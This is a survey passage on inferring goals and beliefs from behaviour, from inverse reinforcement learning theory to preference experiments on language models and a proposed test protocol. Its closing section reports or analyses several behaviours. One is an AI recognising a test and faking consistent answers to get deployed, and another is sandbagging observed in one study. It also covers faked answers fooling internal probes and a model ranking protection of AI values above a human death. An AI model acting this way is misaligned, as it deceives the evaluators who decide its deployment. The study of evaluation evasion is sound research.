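Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that fits a given policy. Their agent is *entropy-regularized*: it maximizes reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable, which leads to exponential noise. They assume that the reward depends only on the situation and the action. The observer can then pick any function v and find exactly one reward for which v(s) is the agent's expected total, bonus included, from situation s:

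R(s, a) = (1/β) · log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) · v(s′),

where the sum runs over the next situations s′. A count of unknowns explains the freedom. The mouse has two actions in each of two rooms, so there are four rewards to find, but its policy supplies only one independent probability per room. The other two numbers are the values of v.

In the hall, the logarithm of the odds of moving rather than staying is

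β · [R(hall, move) − R(hall, stay) + γ · (v(kitchen) − v(hall))].

The observer sees this total but not how much comes from the move itself and how much from what the mouse expects afterwards. A second mouse with the same reward and a different γ weighs the two parts differently. Cao and colleagues prove that the policies of two such agents determine the reward up to a constant if their discount factors or environments differ enough in a precise sense. For the two rooms, any two different discount factors are enough.

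Observing one mouse with a deadline can also be enough to identify its rewards. Suppose the mouse starts in the hall with two steps left and gets nothing after the second. On the last step only immediate rewards matter, so its choices show how the two actions compare within each room. Its choice on the first step shows how much better it is to spend the last step in the kitchen than in the hall. Together these choices determine all four rewards up to a constant, provided the rewards don't change over time.

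If the two environments are nearly alike, however, small errors in estimating the policies become large errors in the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions for two or three experts, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies which environments to choose when demonstrations are hard to obtain. The observer also needs the right discount factors, because wrong ones can exclude the true reward from the set of answers, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024).

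A harder problem arises if the reward can depend on where the agent ends up. Suppose the mouse reaches the kitchen on half its attempts and slips back on the other half. Its reward could be 10 for arriving and 0 for slipping, or −1,000,000 for arriving and 1,000,010 for slipping. Both rewards average 5 per attempt, so they explain the mouse's policy equally well. If the floor dries slightly and the mouse arrives 51% of the time, the first average rises to 5.1 and the second falls to about −20,000.

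This is why Skalse and Abate can prove that a reward inferred in one environment may be maximally wrong in another, by their measure of distance, however small the change between the two. They prove the same for a change in γ, unless the agent's actions have no effect on what happens next. These are worst cases, and an observer who rules out million-point rewards for slipping will do better. But ruling them out is an assumption about the mouse that its policy in the first environment can't support. Cao and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that each action has the same reward in both environments, which is false for a mouse that cares about arriving.

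### Splitting a policy into a reward and a planner

So far the observer has known how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call the procedure that turns a reward into a policy a *planner*. It contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the complete policy π and wants to find a planner p and a reward R such that p(R) = π.

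Any reward R is consistent with a policy π, because there is a planner that ignores its input and always produces π. So if a mouse runs to the cheese, it may like cheese and plan well, or hate cheese and plan as badly as possible. Watching it in more environments doesn't help, because it could plan just as badly there. Whatever someone did to help the mouse, some reward consistent with its behaviour would make their loss at least half the worst possible loss.

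Scientists usually escape results like this by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. They argue as follows:

1. A short program can apply a planner to a reward and output the policy. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Short programs can also turn the policy into three degenerate pairs. One combines a planner that always outputs π with a reward of zero. Another combines a planner that maximizes the next reward with a reward of 1 for whatever π does. The third reverses both signs, so that the agent minimizes a reward of −1 for whatever π does. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
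3. A pair that matches human judgement about a person's mistakes has to contain more information, such as how much an irrelevant number sways what they will pay for wine and for chocolate.
4. So a preference for simplicity favours the degenerate pairs.

The first two steps are proved for any programming language that can express the basic operations briefly. An artificial language could give the sensible pair the shortest name, but choosing that language would require knowing the answer. The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing out that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and that even one person's judgment changes between occasions. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't be used to distinguish what a person wants from what they want to avoid, because reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward gives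 a pair about as simple as the original.

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves reply that the observer needs *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some such assumptions. How strong the assumptions must be is partly an empirical question. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and others tried in 2019 to learn the planner from data and met significant practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate also cite a 2021 study by Chan and others, which found that assuming the wrong planner can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that a more accurate planner reduces them.

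All the theorem's pairs of planner and reward predict the same policy, so someone who knows the whole policy and only wants a forecast can ignore the differences between them. Those differences matter for deciding what would satisfy the agent. The representation theorems don't contradict this result, because they fix the planner in advance. They prove uniqueness only among formulas of one form, and choosing a form means choosing a planner. For an AI system, the observer may also have evidence beyond the policy, such as the code and the training process, that makes it very implausible that the planner minimizes its own reward.

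### A cautious agent misread

An observer who assumes the wrong planner can infer the wrong utility function. The maxmin agent with u(x) = x and P(A) between 0.4 and 0.6 values a unit bet on either side of the untested coin at 0.4. Suppose the observer sees these two values and assumes that the agent thinks the odds are even and maximizes expected utility. With u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, each bet has an expected utility of 0.5, so the observer wrongly concludes that u(0.4) = 0.5 and that the agent is risk-averse.

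The observer then offers the agent a toss of a coin known to be fair, which pays 1 on heads, in exchange for a sure 0.45. The inferred utility function makes the toss worth only 0.4, so the observer predicts that the agent will refuse. But the agent has no doubts about this coin, so it values the toss at 0.5 and accepts.

More data of the same kind would only make the observer more confident. The agent values a bet that pays x on one side of the untested coin at 0.4x for every stake x, and the utility function u(x) = x^0.756 fits all of these values perfectly.

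| Option | Actual value | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on one side of the untested coin, 0 on the other | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 on one side of the untested coin, 0 on the other | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 on one side of the untested coin, 0.5 on the other | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 1 on one side of a fair coin, 0 on the other | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The observer discovers the mistake only by offering a partly hedged bet, as in the third row, or known odds, as in the fourth.

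Skalse and Abate work out in general when a learner that assumes one model of behaviour, but receives data from another, still infers a reward that ranks all policies correctly. A learner that assumes exponential noise can tolerate only a wrong β, and one that assumes perfect optimality can't tolerate any error. Under either assumption, even a slightly wrong discount factor or slightly wrong transition probabilities can make the inferred reward rank policies incorrectly.

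A learner that only needs to identify the best policies can tolerate more error in its model of the agent. It can assume exponential noise based on the agent's optimal values for any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A noisy maxmin agent doesn't meet this condition if the untested coin is in fact fair, because it usually takes a sure 0.45 over a unit bet on the coin, which has an expected reward of 0.5. To the learner, the agent seems to have wrong transition probabilities that change with the bet, giving heads a 40% chance when it bets on heads and a 60% chance when it bets on tails.

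### Methods that infer a set of priors

*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) builds this kind of caution into the planner. The expert judges a plan by its highest expected cost over a set of probability distributions, called the *risk envelope*. This is maxmin expected utility with costs in place of utilities. The axioms are monotonicity, the shifting and scaling properties from the maxmin proof, and superadditivity with the inequality reversed because higher costs are worse.

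Their algorithm finds the envelope by linear programming, since each observed choice rules out some of the possible sets. For one-step decisions with known costs, its predictions converge to the expert's behaviour. For longer plans, they estimate the envelope and the costs together by maximum likelihood. They tested the method on ten people in a driving simulator, who followed an erratic car as closely as they could without hitting it. A minute of driving from each person was enough to distinguish cautious drivers from risk-neutral ones. The method predicted their driving better than a model that minimized expected cost, particularly when a collision was possible. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, speed up the search by choosing situations likely to reveal parts of the envelope's boundary that earlier choices did not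 determine.

The envelope is not necessarily a set of beliefs. An agent could be sure that the untested coin is fair but value every gamble at its average payoff over the worst five sixths of the probability. For a unit bet, that five sixths consists of a half that pays 0 and a third that pays 1, so the agent values the bet at (1/3)/(5/6) = 0.4. Its envelope runs from 0.4 to 0.6, the same as the maxmin agent's prior set. But this agent treats known odds the same way, so it really would take a sure 0.45 over a bet on a coin known to be fair. Singh and colleagues present it as an advantage that one set covers both kinds of caution. This is an advantage for predicting drivers, but an observer interested in beliefs also needs choices at known odds.

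Engineers also design agents to be cautious. A *robust* planner picks the policy with the best worst-case performance over a given set of transition models, and *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) restates this as the behaviour of an ambiguity-averse agent. The usual inverse methods would give wrong results for such a planner, as they do for the maxmin agent. Yet *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that entropy regularization with a single transition model is still the standard setting for results on identifying rewards.

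### What competence reveals about an agent's model of the world

Inverse reinforcement learning takes the environment as known and infers the goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) reverses this, recovering the environment when the goals are known. The agent receives a goal made up of several subgoals and acts to achieve it. Its *failure rate* δ is an upper limit on the fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible chance. The paper assumes this limit holds for all goals with up to n subgoals. It also assumes that the environment has finitely many situations, all reachable from one another, and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent sees everything and doesn't choose at random.

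The observer can then estimate every transition probability P from the agent's policy with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 1/2, an agent that achieves the best possible success rate on goals with 51 subgoals gives an error of at most 0.1. An agent that achieves only half that rate gives the same bound with 101 subgoals.

The proof uses goals that offer a choice. If a robot is told that it can either repair a machine or fetch an engineer, its first move shows which it is more likely to manage. To estimate a coin's chance of heads, the observer could make the agent commit to either "at most k heads in 100 tosses" or "more than k heads". The value of k at which the agent switches gives a good estimate.

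An agent with a range of priors wouldn't reveal its range this way. Suppose the maxmin agent thinks the tosses are independent, with a fixed chance of heads somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. It judges each goal by its worst case, and the two worst cases are at opposite ends of the range. It therefore switches near k = 50, and the observer would recover a probability of 0.5. If the true chance is 0.6 and k is 55, the agent picks "at most 55" and succeeds about 18% of the time, while the other goal would have succeeded about 82% of the time. The theorem's assumption excludes this agent, because reliable success on long goals requires knowing the odds, and an agent that knows the odds has no ambiguity about them.

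Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the next step, its policy places no useful limits on the transition probabilities. Not all of the theorem's conditions are essential. In an experiment with 20 situations and 5 actions, the recovered model had a low average error even though the trained agents failed completely at some goals, and the error fell as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random or see only part of their environment. The estimates are worse for random policies, because an agent that mixes its options can avoid learning exactly which is best.

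Savage's theorem attributes beliefs to any agent that satisfies his axioms, whether or not those beliefs match the world. Richens and colleagues don't need these axioms. They assume that the agent succeeds in the real environment, and they recover how that environment actually works. To recover the agent's own model instead, they assume that the agent succeeds according to that model. The same procedure then works, but it requires assuming that the agent has a single model and acts almost optimally according to it. In both cases, their theorem shows that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

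The earlier paper *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies agents that keep one goal while the environment changes. For example, a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a new drug must know how the drug affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. The paper proves that if an agent chooses optimally after every change of a certain kind, an observer can almost always recover the complete causal model of everything that influences the agent's utility. The observer mixes two changes in varying proportions and notes where the agent's decision flips, much like measuring a belief by finding a point of indifference. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong and weak causal links may be missing from the model. The proof assumes that the observer knows the utility function, that the best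 decision depends on the environment, and that the decision doesn't itself affect the environment.

Real observers rarely see an agent under so many changes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can predict after watching an agent in only one environment. They assume that the agent chooses optimally according to its own causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effect of each decision in that environment.

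In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure level. Half of them, or 20% of all patients, do well on the first treatment, and all of them do well on the second. Now every patient also takes a drug that sets blood pressure to that level. Nobody has seen how either treatment works at that level for the other 60%, so the first treatment could succeed in anything from 20% to 80% of all patients, and the second in anything from 40% to 100%. The ranges overlap, and Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit all the data but recommend opposite treatments. The observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, despite knowing its utility and seeing it predict perfectly before the drug was introduced.

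If the level had been more common, the ranges would have been narrower, and the observer might have been able to rule out one treatment. Bellot and colleagues give the exact condition for this. They also prove that an observer can't determine from behaviour alone whether the AI regards its own decisions as fair or harmful.

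## Preference experiments on language models

An observer can ask a language model thousands of questions, putting each to a fresh copy that has not been given the others. Researchers have mostly used this to test whether a model's choices fit some utility function. Few have studied how models choose when the odds are unknown, which is where cautious agents differ from expected-utility maximizers. The newest models tested, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, already have successors.

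### Consistency with a utility function

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test in which GPT-3.5-Turbo divided 100 points between two goods at each of 25 pairs of prices. In one version, the goods were two assets, each of which paid out in a different one of two equally likely cases. Other versions offered money now or in a month, money for oneself or someone else, and meat or tomatoes. The researchers ran each version 100 times.

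In the version with assets, 95 of the 100 records satisfied GARP, the test for consistent purchases. The average cost-efficiency score was 0.998, compared with 0.980 for people. But the score fell to 0.901 when the prompt gave prices as points per unit instead of units per point, and in the version about sharing money it fell from 0.997 to 0.698. The affordable options were unchanged, so no utility function over payoffs can explain these drops. A high score is also easy to get, since an agent that always spends 50 points on each good scores 1. The prompt also told the model that it was "a human decision maker", so the choices may show how it portrays a person.

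*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, without assigning a persona. Each menu described two investment portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation, and the model chose one by answering with its letter. For seven models with public weights, the researchers read the probability of each letter from the model's internal scores, so they didn't need repeated samples.

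Every model favoured portfolios with a higher return and less risk. Eleven of the 12 scored at least 0.957 out of 1 for transitivity, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. All were risk-averse, but their degree of risk aversion varied almost fourfold. When the two portfolios were identical, most models showed a strong preference for one option letter, so the researchers averaged over both orders in most of their tests. Adding a clearly inferior third portfolio also changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other, which is inconsistent with the exponential model of noisy choice. An observer can therefore trust the models' rankings more than the apparent strength of their preferences.

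These portfolios had no states, so the choices don't reveal beliefs. An observer also can't assume that models follow expected utility when the odds are known. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) found that neither expected utility nor prospect theory, a leading description of human choice, captured how Gemma-2-9B ranked gambles with three outcomes. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and found that models satisfied these axioms more often when they could reason before answering.

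### Utilities fitted to pairwise choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers generally asked each question ten times and presented the options in both orders. They then fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle.

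They also checked these utilities against lotteries, for example by comparing a model's utility for an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing with the average of its utilities for the two prizes. The scale of the fitted utilities comes from how often the model's choices vary, so this comparison tests whether the same scale works for risk. The average error shrank as models became more capable, both for lotteries with stated odds and for events without them, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election. This supports expected utility as an approximation, but the researchers did not test for caution about unknown odds by comparing bets on an event with bets against it.

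Forced choice also makes it hard to tell indifference from an inability to compare the options. When choosing between 3,000 dollars and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first, though it consistently chose the money at 10,000 dollars and the car at 1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the fixed letter as a sign of indifference, and treating it as indifference improved their predictions. However, an agent that can't compare the options could also answer this way. Adding a small bonus to one option would help to show which explanation is right.

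In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) challenged the claim of coherence by varying how desirable the outcomes were. They wrote 100 ladders, each with seven versions of an outcome from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 other outcomes. Fifteen of the 16 model configurations also compared versions from the same ladder directly, and they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But across all 16, the probability of choosing the ladder's outcome over an outside alternative rose without a dip in only 59.5% of cases. Letting GPT-5.4 reason raised its share from 41.3% to 58.6%. The test is strict, because one small dip counts as a failure, and choices still followed the ladders closely enough to be predictable. Still, the results show that a utility function can fit most choices and get small improvements wrong.

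Some of the inconsistency may come from combining runs that rank the options differently. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven open-weight models pairs of jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and atomic half-lives. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted new choices better than a single noisy ranking.

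Their statistical test assumes that every item has the same kind of noise. The model in *Utility Engineering* lets noise differ between items, so choices that follow it can fail the test even if there is only one ranking, although they can't produce a cycle in majority choices like the one above. Several rankings also don't necessarily mean several sets of values. OLMo 3 7B needed the equivalent of almost five rankings for city populations, which more likely reflects patchy knowledge.

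A model's preferences can also depend on the task it is doing when it chooses. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities barely changed with translation, typing errors, option labels or unrelated software logs. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script, or with no writing task. They collected 122,500 choices per model about 50 outcomes. The overall rankings were similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but for the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of the two utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when writing the school essay, but in none of them when it had no writing task.

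These ratios depend on setting the utility of "no change" to zero, and they can become very large when an outcome's utility is close to zero. The changes in ranking don't have this problem. They suggest that the observer is measuring a model in a context, and that a neutral prompt is just one such context.

### Do stated preferences affect behaviour?

Almost all these choices were hypothetical. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the preferences carried over to other work. They fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices by seven models. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate texts, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Other language models compared the texts without seeing the promise.

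Work that models did for the promise of an outcome they had ranked highly won 51.2% of comparisons against work done for one they had ranked low. This is indistinguishable from chance, so the fitted utilities did not predict how well the models worked. The models could have done better, because work done with direct encouragement to make an effort won 76.8% of comparisons against work done with the ordinary prompt. They may not have believed the promise, or may have treated the outcome as irrelevant to the assignment.

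Choices that require a model to actually give something up within a task would be better evidence, but such tasks need careful design. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) describes agents that read letters and gained or lost coins, and acknowledges that some may simply have chosen the action that paid more coins, without weighing the coins against what they wanted to read. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares answers to fifteen standard choice tasks with preferences inferred from strategic games.

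### Choices with unknown odds

The evidence on ambiguity is limited. Tak and colleagues had Qwen3-4B choose between a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and a bet on an urn of unknown composition. They varied the prize and found "near-complete ambiguity aversion" when the model could reason first. But only a red draw won, so an expected-utility maximizer that gives red a probability below one half would make the same choices. Varying the prize also doesn't distinguish maxmin from variational preferences, because agents of either kind with symmetric beliefs would choose the known odds at every stake. That would have required measuring the urn bet's certainty equivalent at each stake.

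*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) also used Ellsberg-style urns, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The study measures how closely choices follow expected utility and explicitly does not test for ambiguity aversion. Its simulations suggest that such a test would be difficult, because choices barely separated beliefs from utilities at realistic sample sizes. Adding lotteries with known odds narrowed the estimates of utility by less than 1%.

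| Study | Lotteries with known odds | Bets with unknown odds | Tests of hedging between those bets | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Hypothetical |
| Buchanan and Foster | Only mean and spread given | No | No | Hypothetical |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Yes | Future events | No | Hypothetical |
| Tak and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with one winning colour | No | Hypothetical |
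| Zhou and Ackerman | No | No | No | Promised in the prompt |

Recall is a particular problem in urn experiments because Ellsberg's question and the usual human answer appear in many textbooks. A model could choose the known odds because it recalls that people do. People's choices can be misleading too. In *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022) changed the experiment slightly and still saw choices much like Ellsberg's, but none of the classical theories of ambiguity could explain them.

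### A protocol for separating the theories

A better experiment would use new material and a prize that matters to the agent's work. Suppose a language-model agent answers customers' questions and can win extra database searches to help it do so. The observer rewards it with tickets, each adding one percentage point to its chance of winning. If the agent maximizes expected utility when the odds are known, its utility is proportional to the number of tickets, so the observer doesn't have to estimate a utility function.

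To produce the uncertain event, the observer creates a file of records marked K or M, in a proportion the agent can't discover, and draws one. Each fresh copy of the agent makes only one choice, between a bet and a sure number of tickets, so it can't hedge across questions. The observer varies the sure number of tickets, the order of the options and the labels K and M, and finds the number at which the agent chooses each option half the time.

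The table gives that amount for four agents, treating 100 tickets as one unit of utility. The variational agent has multiplier preferences with an even best guess and θ ≈ 1.216.

| Bet | Expected utility, P(K) = 0.5 | Expected utility, P(K) = 0.4 | Maxmin, P(K) from 0.4 to 0.6 | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tickets if a fair coin lands heads | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 tickets on K | 50 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
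| 100 tickets on M | 50 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 50 tickets on K | 25 | 20 | 20 | 22.4 |
| 100 tickets on K, 50 on M | 75 | 70 | 70 | 72.4 |
| After the draw, a fair coin decides whether K or M wins 100 tickets | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The observer uses the fair coin to check that the agent treats tickets as the protocol assumes. If the agent values the bets on K and M at less than 100 tickets in total, no single probability fits its choices. The observer can then halve the stake on K to distinguish between the theories of caution, because only maxmin requires the bet's value to halve exactly. Some variational agents can also halve the value exactly, so the observer should try other stakes too.

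All three theories fail unless the bet of 100 on K and 50 on M is worth exactly 50 tickets more than the bet of 50 on K. The last bet distinguishes caution from a dislike of the word "unknown". A cautious agent recognizes that this bet is a hedge and prefers it to a sure 45 tickets, while an agent that avoids any mention of unknown odds takes the 45.

The main comparisons remain valid even if copies of a model have different beliefs. If every copy maximizes expected utility, each copy's values for K and M add up to 100 tickets. The average values also add up to 100, provided the question doesn't affect which beliefs a copy has. Similarly, halving the stake halves the average value across any mixture of maxmin agents.

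But the difference between 20 and 22.4 tickets is small. With exponential noise and β = 10, the maxmin agent takes a sure 21 tickets over the halved bet about 52% of the time, and the variational agent about 46%. Telling the two agents apart reliably would take roughly 500 choices at that one offer. A larger prize may widen the gap.

The observer can test for imitation by adapting a method from *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), in which models are told how most people chose in an experiment. The observer would tell half the copies that most people took the bet and the other half that most refused it. If the copies' choices follow these reports, those choices are poor evidence of the agent's own beliefs. Repeating the protocol in several jobs would show how much the results depend on context. To learn more about the shape of the prior set, the observer could add a third type of record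 with a known share, as in the portfolio experiment by Dembo and colleagues.

### What a system could conceal

A system that recognizes the protocol could hide its objective, its range of priors and its response to higher stakes. It would only have to pick a harmless utility function and one probability, then answer every question using the expected-utility formula. Those answers would satisfy all the axioms, so checking their consistency would not detect the deception.

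With real prizes, an agent loses something by pretending, but the loss may be too small to deter it. A maxmin agent that pretends to think K and M equally likely must take the bet on K over a sure 45 tickets, although it values the bet at only 40. It gives up 5 tickets, or a 5% chance of some extra searches. If passing the test leads to deployment, and the agent values deployment more than that chance, pretending is worthwhile.

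The observer can make the test harder to recognize by building the same choices into ordinary work. For example, an agent could assign jobs to a server with a known failure rate, assign them to one of two new servers, or hedge by dividing them between the new servers. If the agent is cautious here but not in the explicit test, it may be concealing something, but the difference alone doesn't prove this, because Trhlik and colleagues found large shifts between contexts without any sign of deception. Matching results don't rule out concealment either, since the system may have recognized both tests.

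Models can also conceal their preferences by doing poorer work. When Zhou and Ackerman attached a harmful cause to the competition, the models' work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no cause, even after outright refusals were excluded. They say this looks like *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. An observer who saw only the weaker work might have mistaken it for a lack of ability.

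If a system recognizes a test and fakes its answers, looking inside the model won't necessarily reveal this. Buchanan and Foster's method gives exact answer probabilities, but only for the prompt used, which the system may have recognized as a test. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict utilities from a model's internal activity, using its answers as the training data, so if those answers were faked, the probes would learn to predict the faked preferences.
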